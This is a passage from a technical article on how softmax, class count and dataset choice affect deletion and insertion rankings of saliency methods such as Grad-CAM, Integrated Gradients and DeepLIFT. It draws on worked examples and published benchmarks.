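Both curves in the table end at $1/K$, because a margin of zero makes all classes equally likely. The blank-image probability, which is what the classifier gives the class once all the image's information is gone, equals $1/K$ only if the classifier gives every class the same probability. A network without bias terms does this for an all-zero input, because every layer outputs zeros and so all the logits are zero. Most networks have bias terms, but *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that the output is often still near zero.

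A network doesn't always give a black image nearly equal probabilities for every class. In *Baseline Computation for Attribution Methods Based on Interpolated Inputs*, Lerma and Lucas (2022) gave a completely black image to VGG19, an ImageNet network. Equal probabilities would have been 0.001 for each class. VGG19 gave 0.076 to "matchstick", 0.057 to "nematode" and 0.03 to "digital clock", and as little as 0.00001 to other classes. Lerma and Lucas then adjusted the pixels by at most about 5 on the 0–255 scale. The image still looked black, but the probabilities now ranged only from 0.0001 to 0.0036. As Picard and colleagues argue, which image counts as empty depends on the network, and an image that looks empty to people may not be empty for the network.

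With a thousand classes, even the most probable class for a blank image got less than 8%. A two-class network must give one class at least 50%, because its two probabilities add up to 1. If the cat logit for a blank image is 2.9 higher than the dog logit, the network gives "cat" a probability of 95%. Deletion curves for cat photographs may then stay high throughout, while those for dog photographs fall to 0.05.

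If half the test photographs are cats and half are dogs, the average curve ends at (0.95 + 0.05)/2 = 0.5, although each photograph's own curve ends at 0.95 or 0.05. The average would also end at 0.5 for a classifier that gave both classes equal probability. With $K$ classes, the average always ends at $1/K$ if every photograph ends as the same blank picture and each class has equally many photographs, because the class probabilities for that picture sum to 1. To find out whether a network leans towards one class, the evaluator therefore has to plot each class separately.

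A lean like this also changes which images affect the ranking most. As long as a cat's curve stays between 0.95 and 0.9975, two methods can't differ by more than about 0.05 on that photograph. On a dog photograph they can differ by almost 0.95, so the average mostly reflects how the methods score on dogs. A cat's curve could leave that narrow range, though, because removing the cat's face first might leave something that looks more like a dog, and the probability would dip before it recovered.

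Some saliency methods also need a blank image, called a baseline. For Integrated Gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check that the baseline's score is near zero. If the score is a probability, no baseline can score near zero for both cat and dog, because the two probabilities sum to 1. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) argues for a baseline on the classifier's decision boundary, where each of two classes has a probability of 0.5. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) also places the neutral input there. The two rules nearly agree on ImageNet, because the neutral probability for 1,000 classes is 0.001, which is close to zero. On Dogs vs. Cats, the choice of rule determines whether the map accounts for a rise from 0 to 1 or from 0.5 to 1.

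### Evidence against "dog" is evidence for "cat"

With two classes, the probability depends only on the difference between the logits:

$$p_{\text{cat}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(S_{\text{cat}}-S_{\text{dog}})}}$$

Adding 10 to both logits changes nothing, and lowering the dog logit by 2 does exactly as much for "cat" as raising the cat logit by 2. Many saliency methods nevertheless explain the cat logit alone. In this invented example, four regions of a cat photograph each add a fixed amount to the two logits:

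| Region | Cat logit | Dog logit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Pointed ears | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Short muzzle | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Collar | 1 | 2 | −1 |

The two logits total 6 and 3, so the probability of "cat" is 0.953. A map of the cat logit ranks the fur first and the muzzle last. However, removing the fur leaves the probability at 0.953, and the muzzle matters as much as the ears. A map of the difference between the logits ranks the ears and muzzle first, and removing both lowers the probability to 0.269. Over all four steps, the deletion score is 0.823 for the cat-logit map and 0.499 for the difference map.

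The collar has a negative score in the difference map for "cat" because it supports "dog". In a two-class problem, the negative part of one class's difference map is the positive part of the other's, so a method that keeps only positive values discards all the evidence for the other class. It also gives every discarded pixel a score of zero, so their removal order is arbitrary. The discarded part can be large. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, kept the negative values in Grad-CAM maps of bird photographs, and the negative areas were much larger than the positive ones in all the images they selected for one comparison.

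With more than two classes, the gradient of the probability has a similar form:

$$\nabla p_t = p_t(1-p_t)\Big(\nabla S_t - \sum_{s\neq t}\alpha_s \nabla S_s\Big), \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{p_s}{1-p_t}$$

Here $t$ is the target class, and the weights $\alpha_s$ add up to 1. The probability's gradient is proportional to the target logit's gradient minus a weighted average of the other classes' logit gradients, in which the most likely classes have the largest weights. With two classes, the only other class has a weight of 1, and the bracket is the logit difference. Wang and Wang proved that this holds for several other methods, including Grad-CAM without its final step of discarding negative values. A developer can therefore get a contrastive map by explaining the probability instead of the logit.

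Wang and Wang tested the effect on nine convolutional networks and the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They changed each image very slightly in the direction given by the gradient of the logit or of the probability. Following the logit's gradient raised the logit, but accuracy didn't rise to match. Following the probability's gradient raised both the probability and the accuracy. Eriksson and colleagues repeated the experiment and found the same pattern, but only after Wang and Wang told them that the actual limit on the size of the changes was three times the published one.

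LRP's maps can ignore the rival class completely. In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018), LRP produced the same map for "zebra" and "African elephant" on a picture containing both animals, while a contrastive version of LRP separated the two. LRP can't behave this way in every version and on every network, because it has high Focus scores on Dogs vs. Cats.

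Researchers disagree on whether explaining one logit does more harm with few classes or with many. Wang and Wang expect more harm with many, because with $K$ classes a single logit uses only $1/K$ of the network's last layer. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) observed the reverse in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*. They trained networks to output a chosen class whenever a small trigger pattern appeared, so they knew which pixels a map should mark. Grad-CAM did better when it explained probabilities, and Integrated Gradients and its relatives did better with logits. These differences shrank as the number of classes rose from CIFAR-10 to a traffic-sign dataset to ImageNet.

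The three datasets also differ in image size and content, so class count may not be the reason. Another possible reason is how the weights $\alpha_s$ are spread across the classes. Subtracting a sibling class's map changes a lot if that class holds most of the remaining probability, but if hundreds of unrelated classes share it, their maps may largely cancel out. Wang and Wang saw something similar when they subtracted the plain average of the maps for the 199 other bird species, which left the Grad-CAM maps almost unchanged.

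### Sibling breeds on ImageNet

On ImageNet, the strongest competing class for a dog breed is often another breed. Suppose the correct breed's logit is 2 above that of a similar breed and 12 above those of the other 998 classes, which gives it a probability of 0.876. Removing a detail that adds 3 to the correct breed's logit alone, such as the shape of the ears, cuts its probability to 0.260 and makes the similar breed the top class at 0.708. Removing general dog features that add 3 to both breeds' logits lowers the correct breed's probability only to 0.795. In Dogs vs. Cats, removing the general dog features would reduce the dog class's lead by everything they add to it, while removing the ear shape would reduce the lead only as far as that shape distinguishes dogs from cats.

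A method that marks the whole animal could therefore do well with two classes and badly with a thousand, even if it gave the same map in both cases. For example, Grad-CAM highlighted the bird for both species in the fulmar and albatross photograph, which actually showed an albatross. Blurring the areas that Grad-CAM marked as evidence against "albatross" should have raised that class's probability, but lowered it from 0.221 to 0.013. Blurring the areas that the contrastive map marked as evidence against "albatross" raised it to 0.835.

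Wang and Wang kept only the areas of each image with positive relevance for the second most likely class, then measured that class's share of the top two classes' combined probability. For images of birds, the share rose from 0.29 to 0.41 with ordinary Grad-CAM and to 0.78 with the contrastive version. The effect was similar for datasets of aircraft, food, flowers and cars. They used only images whose second class had a probability above 0.1, which favours a contrastive method because such images have a plausible second class to contrast with the first.

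*Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) argues that earlier measures for saliency maps focus on global features, which makes it hard to use them to validate small local ones. It supplements the usual insertion and deletion tests with a measure of how compact a map is. The breed example suggests that deletion can detect a decisive detail if each step removes few enough pixels to isolate it.

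Whether the prediction moves to a sibling class depends on how the evaluator removes pixels. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out random square patches of ImageNet photographs. ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", apparently because of the pattern of black squares. By the time a quarter of the image was gone, the predictions had little to do with the original subject. A vision transformer can skip the missing patches instead of processing them as black, and when Jain and colleagues used one that way, its wrong answers stayed related to the original class.

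The sibling account therefore explains the results of gentle removal better than those of black squares on a convolutional network. Black squares can leave a chequered picture, which an ImageNet network can classify as a crossword puzzle. A cat-and-dog network has no such class, so the same pattern has to push it towards one of the two animals.

### When the softmax can change the order of methods

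The softmax shrinks differences between methods, but it can't reverse them for a single image at a single removal step. In the equal-margin formula, a smaller margin always means a lower probability, whatever the number of classes, so the method that leaves the smaller margin has the better deletion result with two classes and with a thousand.

That guarantee disappears once the evaluator averages. Suppose method A leaves 50% of the margin on each of two images, while method B leaves 75% on one and 25% on the other. Both leave 50% on average. The probabilities come from the first table:

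| Classes | Method A, average | Method B, average | Better (lower) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (0.953 + 0.953)/2 = 0.953 | (0.989 + 0.818)/2 = 0.903 | B |
| 1,000 | (0.389 + 0.389)/2 = 0.389 | (0.941 + 0.025)/2 = 0.483 | A |

With two classes, the probability falls mostly near the end, so B gains a lot from the image where it removed 75% of the margin. With a thousand classes, it falls mostly in the middle, so A gets both images past the steepest part and B gets only one. The same numbers could describe two removal steps on a single photograph, so averaging over steps can also reverse the order. The example shows that class count alone can change a ranking, but not how often it does.

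### Ways to correct the scores

Evaluators can avoid the squeeze by scoring logits, as Gevaert and colleagues did. But training fixes only the differences between logits. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that adding the same function of the image to every logit can change the logits' gradients arbitrarily without affecting the network's probabilities or training loss. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) used this as an attack. Grad-CAM's maps for a soccer ball became wrong when computed from the altered logits, but stayed the same when computed from probabilities. Scoring the cat logit would also reverse the result of the four-region example. The cat-logit map would win, 1.75 to 3.00, even though it ranks the useless fur first.

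Scoring logit differences solves this. Two classes have only one such difference, but with a thousand, the evaluator has to choose which other class to compare against, and the runner-up can change as pixels are removed. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest subtracting the average over all classes from the last layer's weights, but most ImageNet classes are irrelevant to any given photograph.

The log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, compares the target with all its rivals and gives the strongest ones the most weight. In the equal-margin case it equals $m-\ln(K-1)$, so it falls at the same rate as the margin and doesn't flatten near a probability of 1. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) recommends it for language models for a similar reason, since its gradient doesn't vanish as the model becomes certain, while the gradient of the usual loss does.

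None of these scores has an upper limit, so a few images with huge margins can dominate the average. They also don't make datasets comparable, since halving the margin in the first example lowers the log-odds by 3 with two classes and by 6.5 with a thousand.

Another correction is to rescale the curve so that it runs from 1 for the full image to 0 for the blank one. *Restricting the Flow* (2020) uses

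$$s = \frac{p-b}{t_1-b}$$

where $t_1$ is the average top probability on the original images and $b$ is the average output on fully degraded ones. In the first example, this changes the deletion scores from 0.877 and 0.463 to 0.758 and 0.464. The gap shrinks from 0.41 to 0.29 but doesn't close, because rescaling moves the ends of a curve without straightening its bend. It can't change a ranking within one dataset either, since every method's average goes through the same formula. It also hides the two-class mixture. With $b$ at 0.5, the cat curves end at about 0.9 and the dog curves at about −0.9, and the average still ends neatly at 0.

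*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025) rescales each average curve by its own highest and lowest points to compare networks that differ in confidence. Using this rescaling to compare methods on one network could change their order. A score of 0.30 from a curve between 0 and 1 stays at 0.30, while a score of 0.35 from a curve between 0.1 and 1 becomes 0.28. Rescaling each image separately would deal with the mixture but would magnify noise. For a cat image whose probability starts at 0.9975 and ends at 0.95, a fluctuation of 0.01 would become 0.21.

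Evaluators can also ignore probabilities and count how often the predicted label changes. In the first example, this removes the effect of class count. At half the margin, the thousand-class classifier gives the target a probability of only 0.389, but each of the other 999 classes gets 0.0006, so the predicted label doesn't change until the margin reaches zero, as with two classes. In *EvalAttAI*, Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) similarly plotted accuracy in their deletion and insertion curves, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and compared each method with a random map.

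Counting label changes loses detail. In a two-class problem, a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 is counted, but a fall from 0.99 to 0.51 is not. With the cat-leaning network, many cat photographs might never change label under any method. On ImageNet, a switch to a related breed counts the same as a switch to "crossword puzzle". The unusual appearance of damaged images can also still affect label counts. When Jain and colleagues blacked out the patches that LIME ranked highest for ResNet-50, the labels changed at roughly the same rate as when they blacked out patches at random.

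## Do rankings hold across larger collections of datasets?

In larger benchmarks, broad groups of methods sometimes rank in the same order across datasets, but the best method often changes. Most of the evidence comes from three benchmarks. None includes Dogs vs. Cats, and only one has a two-class image dataset.

Gevaert and colleagues scored 14 methods on eight datasets, using 256 correctly classified images from each. Their 2024 journal version still gives the number as 14, but its table lists 17, with XRAI, Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM added. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2024) ranked eight methods in 26 test cases, each a combination of dataset, network and removal order. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 methods on ImageNet and ten sets of medical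 images.

| Benchmark | Methods | Datasets | Classes per dataset | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gevaert and colleagues | 14 (later 17) | 8 | 10 to 1,000 | one convolutional design for each image size |
| Duan and colleagues | 8 | 4 | 45 to 1,000 | six convolutional designs |
| Kowsar and colleagues | 11 | 11 | 2 to 1,000 | one convolutional network and two transformers |

Many earlier studies used too little variety of data to reveal a change in ranking. Duan and colleagues list 15 of them, including the Focus study. Twelve used ImageNet, six of them exclusively, and only three of the 15 tested whether their results were consistent.

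### Which methods beat a random map?

Gevaert and colleagues first tested whether each method does better than a map of random numbers. For every image, they took the difference between the method's score and the random map's score. They then divided the average difference by the standard deviation of the differences to get an effect size called Cohen's d.

For example, if a method beats the random map by 0.10 on average and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.20, Cohen's d is 0.5. The paired t-test multiplies this by the square root of the number of images, which is 16 for 256 images, so t is 8. Even an effect size of 0.25 gives a t of 4, which is significant at their threshold of 0.01 after a correction for testing 17 methods. A method can therefore pass the test with a small effect, and two methods that both pass can still perform very differently.

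They repeated the test for more than a dozen measures, including deletion and insertion. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, most methods beat the random map on nearly all measures. On FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, several methods did significantly worse than the rest:

- Grad-CAM and its relatives
- Guided Backpropagation and Deconvolution, an older method that differs from it only at the rectifiers
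- SmoothGrad and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the noisy gradient maps instead of their average

Both datasets have ten classes of 28×28 grayscale images, and Gevaert and colleagues trained the same small network design on each. Image size and class count therefore cannot explain why these methods fell behind on clothes. The pictures showed different subjects, and the network learned different weights from them.

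### From ten classes to a hundred

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 allow the opposite comparison. Both contain small colour photographs, and the network design was the same, but CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes.

The methods split into the same two groups on both datasets. One group makes coarse maps. It contains the Grad-CAM family, LIME, KernelSHAP and XRAI, which adds up Integrated Gradients scores over whole regions of the image. The other group makes fine-grained maps and contains three methods:

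- DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference image, and passes the differences back to the pixels.
- DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT maps over several reference images to approximate Shapley values.
- Expected Gradients averages Integrated Gradients maps over many baselines, which it takes from the training images.

The coarse methods beat the fine-grained ones on some measures and lose to them on others. Gevaert and colleagues had found the same split in their 2022 preprint, which covered fewer methods. They used a different statistical test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank, which doesn't assume that the score differences are normally distributed.

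The broad pattern therefore held when the number of classes rose tenfold, but changing the subject of the photographs had a larger effect. SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, matches CIFAR-10 in image size, class count and network design. On SVHN, though, DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and Expected Gradients beat the random map on every measure, so the trade-off between coarse and fine-grained methods was much less visible.

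The CIFAR comparison has limits. Gevaert and colleagues scored logits, so the softmax couldn't distort their deletion and insertion curves, but rankings could still change between datasets in the many papers that score probabilities. They also describe the results by groups of methods, so the order within a group could differ between the two datasets. The CIFAR-100 network was less accurate too, reaching 90.6% only when the right class could be anywhere in its top five guesses, while the CIFAR-10 network reached at least 90% accuracy.

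The three datasets with larger images (ImageNet, Places-365 and Caltech-256) differed less from one another. The split between coarse and fine-grained methods appeared on all three. Gevaert and colleagues suggest that the split may depend on how complex the classification problem is or how large the images are.

Gevaert and colleagues tested two-class problems only on tabular data, not images. They trained small networks on four tabular datasets, two with 2 classes, one with 3 and one with 6. Results were very similar across all four, except on two measures, which count how many features the evaluator must remove or restore before the predicted label changes. On the two-class datasets, these measures were much worse at separating the methods from a random baseline. The researchers suggest that this is because a blank input gets the original label about half the time, and they call for further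 experiments.

### Agreement from image to image

A ranking for a whole dataset can hide disagreement among its images. To measure this, Gevaert and colleagues ranked the methods separately for every image and computed Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the disagreement between the images' rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means the ranking of the methods is the same for every image, and 0 means the rankings are no more alike than random ones.

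Most measures had low alpha values. Agreement was usually highest on MNIST and FashionMNIST, but the 32-pixel and 224-pixel datasets showed no clear pattern by image size. Insertion was among the least consistent measures on almost every dataset. To demonstrate how to choose measures for ImageNet, Gevaert and colleagues ran a pilot with 64 images and kept the measures with an alpha of at least 0.3. At an alpha of 0.3, rankings still differ between images 70% as much as they would by chance.

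The average ranking can be correct even when agreement is low, but it is less useful for explaining a single picture. The order can also change easily on a new dataset, because a slightly different mix of images can change which method ranks first.

### Agreement from dataset to dataset

Duan and colleagues compared whole rankings of eight methods on four datasets: ImageNet, Places-365, Food-101 and NWPU-RESISC45, which contains satellite and aerial photographs in 45 classes. They trained or downloaded networks for each dataset. The methods were the plain gradient, Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation, Deconvolution, DeepLIFT, LRP and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Guided Backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. For each test case, they plotted the network's accuracy as they removed pixels, then ranked the methods by the area under the curve. Because they used accuracy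 instead of probability, their results can't be due to the softmax.

For three of the datasets (the aerial photographs, Food-101 and ImageNet), they used the same three network designs, ResNet-18, Inception-v4 and VGG-19. Counting both removal orders, this allowed 18 comparisons in which only the dataset changed and another 18 in which only the network design changed. They called a Spearman correlation above 0.8 strong.

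| What changed | Comparisons | Strong correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 18 | 5 |
| Network design | 18 | 2 |
| Removal order (most or least relevant first) | 9 | 0 |

Two datasets can meet the 0.8 threshold even if they disagree on the best method. With eight methods, the best one can drop to fourth on another dataset, with the next three each moving up a place, and the correlation is still 0.86. The rankings changed more than this in the 13 dataset comparisons that fell below 0.8.

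Two random rankings of eight methods would correlate above 0.8 only about one time in a hundred, so five strong correlations out of 18 are still many more than chance would give. The rankings partly carry over between datasets, but not enough to use them to choose a method.

Guided Backpropagation is the clearest example of a method whose ranking changed with the dataset. With VGG-19 and the most relevant pixels removed first, it did very well on ImageNet but came third from last on Food-101. Accuracy probably doesn't explain the difference, because VGG-19 scored 65.6% on ImageNet and 66.6% on Food-101, according to the supplement by Duan and colleagues. LRP's ranking changed just as much between models on the same dataset. On ImageNet, it was the worst method with Inception-v4 but did much better with ResNet-18 and VGG-19.

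Random noise in the procedure doesn't seem to cause all this movement. Duan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the aerial photographs and saved it after 50, 100, 150 and 200 passes through the data. When they removed the most relevant pixels first, the ranking after 200 passes differed in only one respect from those after 100 and 150, and slightly more from the one after 50. The other removal order gave a similar result. These checkpoints have closely related weights, so we can't tell from their agreement how much a fresh training run or a fresh sample of images would change the order.

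Duan and colleagues also tested ROAD (Remove and Debias), which replaces removed pixels with a noisy blend of their neighbours so that the shape of the gap reveals less about the class. ROAD's designers had found that it made the rankings from the two removal orders agree. Duan and colleagues applied it to two dataset and network pairs in both removal orders and found no strong correlations among the four rankings. On Food-101 with Inception-v4, LRP was the best method in one removal order and the worst in the other.

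For several methods, including Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, removing the least relevant pixels first even reduced accuracy under ROAD faster than removing the most relevant first. One possible reason is that the lowest scores in a signed map are strongly negative, and pixels with those scores may matter a lot to the network despite being ranked "least relevant".

Every dataset in this benchmark has at least 45 classes, so the benchmark doesn't directly test two-class problems. Duan and colleagues respond to the disagreement by combining all 26 rankings into a single leaderboard.

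### Grad-CAM's double reversal

Kowsar and colleagues include a two-class dataset. Their ten medical datasets come from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images, which they enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels. They tested a ResNet-50, a vision transformer called ViT-Base, and the image encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. Six of their 11 methods are Integrated Gradients or variants of it. The other five are the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation, Grad-CAM and Occlusion.

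The two-class set is BreastMNIST, which has 156 breast ultrasound images in its test set. MedMNIST has a second two-class set, PneumoniaMNIST, but Kowsar and colleagues left it out. They give class imbalance as the reason in the main text, but the high variance of its scores in the supplement. Excluding a dataset because its scores are unstable could make the overall results look more stable than they are.

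With ResNet-50, Grad-CAM has the best insertion score and the worst deletion score of all 11 methods on ImageNet, but the worst insertion score and the best deletion score on BreastMNIST. The next table shows Grad-CAM and three other methods. "IG + SmoothGrad" averages Integrated Gradients maps over noisy copies of the image, and Guided IG replaces the straight path from the baseline with one that adapts to the gradients.

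| Method | ImageNet insertion | ImageNet deletion | Difference | BreastMNIST insertion | BreastMNIST deletion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.630 | 0.165 | 0.465 | 0.474 | 0.411 | 0.063 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.564 | 0.083 | 0.481 | 0.769 | 0.901 | −0.132 |
| IG + SmoothGrad | 0.501 | 0.058 | 0.443 | 0.791 | 0.724 | 0.067 |
| Guided IG | 0.279 | 0.038 | 0.241 | 0.838 | 0.745 | 0.093 |

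The two reversals may be a single effect. Grad-CAM has the highest insertion and deletion scores of any method on ImageNet, and the lowest of both on BreastMNIST. When pixels were inserted or deleted in Grad-CAM's order, the altered images kept a relatively high probability on ImageNet and a relatively low one on BreastMNIST. Because a high score is good for insertion and bad for deletion, one overall shift in probability looks like two reversals in the ranking.

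Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, as Møller and colleagues do, cancels any shift that affects both equally. Grad-CAM then ranks second of 11 on ImageNet and third on BreastMNIST. The two rankings are still almost unrelated overall, with a Spearman correlation of 0.01. SmoothGrad now falls furthest, from first to last.

The shape of the maps could explain the shift. Grad-CAM's maps are blob-like, so following them removes or restores whole areas at a time. A dog photograph with one area removed still has intact areas that an ImageNet network can recognise, whereas removing scattered pixels damages the texture everywhere. On BreastMNIST, the ResNet-50 may give its default class a high probability when an image is speckled. If most test images belong to that class, methods with scattered maps will get high scores on both insertion and deletion.

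Removing a blob might instead push the network towards the other class, because tumours often appear as dark areas on an ultrasound scan and the blacked-out area could resemble one. Kowsar and colleagues didn't test either idea. Plotting the curves separately for each class and repeating the test with a different removal value would be a good way to start testing them.

The two transformers' scores on BreastMNIST fit the idea of a default class, although they don't show the double reversal. For both transformers, most methods score around 0.33 on both insertion and deletion, with standard deviations of about 0.45. If a third of the images scored 1 and the rest scored 0, the average would be 0.33 and the standard deviation 0.47. The scores for individual images are therefore close to 0 or 1, as they would be if the network gave nearly every altered image the same class, whichever pixels the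 evaluator had changed.

The two transformers' scores also nearly match each other. Grad-CAM gets 0.330 for insertion and 0.354 for deletion with both ViT-Base and CLIP. This could happen if both networks default to the same class, or if there was a mistake with the files. In either case, these scores contain little information about the methods.

Having two classes can't be the whole explanation for the double reversal, because it also occurs on PathMNIST, which has nine. These are Grad-CAM's places among the 11 methods with ResNet-50, worked out from the scores in the supplement:

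| Dataset | Classes | Place on insertion | Place on deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 1 | 11 |
| OrganAMNIST | 11 | 11 | 5 |
| OrganCMNIST | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| OrganSMNIST | 11 | 7 | 11 |
| PathMNIST | 9 | 11 | 1 |
| BloodMNIST | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| TissueMNIST | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| DermaMNIST | 7 | 6 | 11 |
| RetinaMNIST | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| OCTMNIST | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| BreastMNIST | 2 | 11 | 1 |

Grad-CAM's rank doesn't follow the number of classes. The three organ datasets all have 11 classes and show CT slices, cut in a different direction for each dataset, yet Grad-CAM ranks fifth on deletion for one and last for the other two. On BloodMNIST and OrganCMNIST it ranks last on both scores, which an overall shift in probability can't explain.

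The TissueMNIST and RetinaMNIST rows deserve less weight than the others. Kowsar and colleagues say they used only networks that separated the classes well, but their supplement marks these two datasets as cases where the ResNet-50 put practically all test images into one class. Restricting the test to correctly classified images would then leave mostly images of that class.

### Problems with the average ranks

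Kowsar and colleagues rank the methods on each of six measures and average the ranks. The measures are insertion, deletion, infidelity, sensitivity, PIC and AIC. Infidelity measures the gap between the map's predictions and the actual effect of small random changes to the image. Sensitivity measures how much the map changes when the image changes slightly. Lower scores are better on both infidelity and sensitivity.

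PIC and AIC both start from a blurred image and restore the highest-scored regions first. PIC is meant to track the network's confidence, and AIC is meant to track whether the predicted class is right. They should give different numbers, but in the supplement's tables their means and standard deviations match to three decimals for every method. Either one column was copied from the other or the code computed the same quantity twice. The average rank therefore includes the same result twice.

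Counting PIC and AIC as one metric changes the order of the methods. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Grad-CAM ranks first on insertion, PIC and AIC, third on infidelity, tenth on sensitivity and last on deletion. Its average rank across these six metrics is 4.50, which puts it second. When PIC and AIC are counted once, its average becomes 5.20, and IG + SmoothGrad moves ahead of it with 5.00.

PIC and AIC can also barely distinguish good Grad-CAM maps from bad ones on the medical images. With ResNet-50, Grad-CAM's average score is 0.500 on all ten datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.00 on nine and 0.01 on the other, so practically every image gets the same score.

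The average ranks in the main paper also differ from those in the supplement. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Grad-CAM comes first in the paper with an average rank of 2.67, while Guided Backpropagation comes first in the supplement with 3.83. On BreastMNIST, the plain gradient comes first in the paper and Occlusion comes first in the supplement. The paper's overall ranking also lists a method in twelfth place, although there are only 11 methods.

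These differences affect one of the paper's main recommendations. Kowsar and colleagues call Grad-CAM the most reliable default for ViT-Base because it leads in their table on ImageNet and on three of the five kinds of medical image. But if we average the supplement's ranks for each kind of image, Grad-CAM ties for first on ImageNet and leads on none of the medical kinds. Guided Backpropagation leads on CT scans, microscopy and skin images.

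The individual insertion and deletion scores are safer to use than the average ranks because they don't depend on the duplicated column. Rerunning the benchmark would still be worthwhile before using any of these tables to choose a method for a hospital.

### Groups that hold and winners that change

Some features of the rankings hold across datasets. One comes from a test that randomises all of a network's weights and checks whether the saliency map changes. A map that hardly changes can't be a good account of what the network learned. Gevaert and colleagues ran this test on all eight of their datasets and counted a method as failing when its maps before and after randomisation had a rank correlation above 0.2. On every dataset, the plain gradient, Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients had low correlations, while Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM had relatively high ones. Gevaert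 and colleagues conclude that the two guided methods fail the test on all eight datasets.

Other methods' results varied between datasets even on this pass-or-fail test. XRAI passed on MNIST, the only dataset its designers had used for this test, but failed on others. Passing also doesn't prove quality, because a very noisy map can pass just by looking different every time.

The split between coarse and fine-grained methods also held on five of the eight datasets, all of them colour photographs. It helps predict which methods will do well on which kind of measure, but it doesn't establish that one group is better.

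Methods that rank highest with several networks on one dataset can still rank lowest on another. In the medical benchmark, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and IG + SmoothGrad have the three best insertion scores on ImageNet with all three networks, but the three worst on BreastMNIST with ResNet-50. All three methods produce smoother maps than the plain gradient, so smoothness may improve insertion scores on ImageNet and worsen them on BreastMNIST.

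Two further benchmarks suggest more consistent rankings than this. In *COSE*, Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023) measured how saliency maps respond to simple changes to an image, and found that Grad-CAM did better than the other methods. They also found that Grad-CAM's maps varied too little on datasets with very similar classes, such as species of bird. Their measure tests whether maps respond sensibly to these changes, without removing any pixels, so Grad-CAM can score best on it and still have a poor deletion score.

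The other is LATEC, from *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), in which Klein, Lüth and colleagues compared 17 methods using 20 measures. Expected Gradients ranked first overall, although the researchers also warn that conflicting measures can make rankings unreliable. An overall winner is the method with the best average, which may not be the best choice for a particular dataset.

The top-ranked method varies a great deal from dataset to dataset. In the average ranks from the medical benchmark's supplement, eight of the 11 methods come first or tie for first on at least one dataset with ResNet-50. The problems with those averages make the winner on any one dataset doubtful, but a method that was clearly best everywhere should still have won more often.

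Even two closely related methods can swap ranks between datasets. DeepSHAP is a version of DeepLIFT that needs more computation, and the two perform almost the same on every dataset when tested against a random map. Gevaert and colleagues also compared them directly by counting the share of images on which each did better. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP won on 60–80% of the images for most measures. On CIFAR-10 the difference was much smaller, and on MNIST DeepLIFT won on a majority of the images for almost all measures. CIFAR-10 and MNIST both have ten classes, so the number of classes can't explain why the results differ between those two datasets. A developer who chose DeepSHAP for its ImageNet results would use more computation than DeepLIFT needs and, by these measures, get worse maps of handwritten digits.

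## When the ranking changes, is the dataset the cause?

We usually can't tell whether the dataset caused the change, because changing the dataset also changes the network, its accuracy and its response to removed pixels. Switching the network or the value that replaces removed pixels can reorder saliency methods even when the test photographs stay the same. Experiments with artificial images, which come closer to answering the question, show that methods' results can change a lot between tasks even when every task has two classes. A change in ranking between Dogs vs. Cats and ImageNet therefore need not come from the number of classes.

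### Accuracy

Arias-Duart and colleagues linked the success of LRP and LIME on Dogs vs. Cats to the networks' accuracy, which was much higher there than on ImageNet. Accuracy could matter because a network that is bad at recognising peacocks may base its "peacock" score on bits of texture from all over a mosaic. A saliency map that showed this faithfully would get a poor Focus score.

Results from a single dataset suggest that accuracy isn't the main cause. Nielsen and colleagues ranked six methods by deletion on three CIFAR-10 networks: an ordinary ResNet-18 with 84% accuracy, a ResNet-18 trained on noisy images with 70%, and a Bayesian network, which estimates its own uncertainty, with 68%. Spearman's correlation between the published rankings is 0.60 for the first and second networks, but only 0.31 for the second and third. The rankings agreed least for the two networks with almost the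 same accuracy. Three networks are too few to rule accuracy out, and their training differed too, but the results show that similar accuracy doesn't guarantee similar rankings. Similarly, Duan and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation's place changed between ImageNet and Food-101, although VGG-19 was about equally accurate on both.

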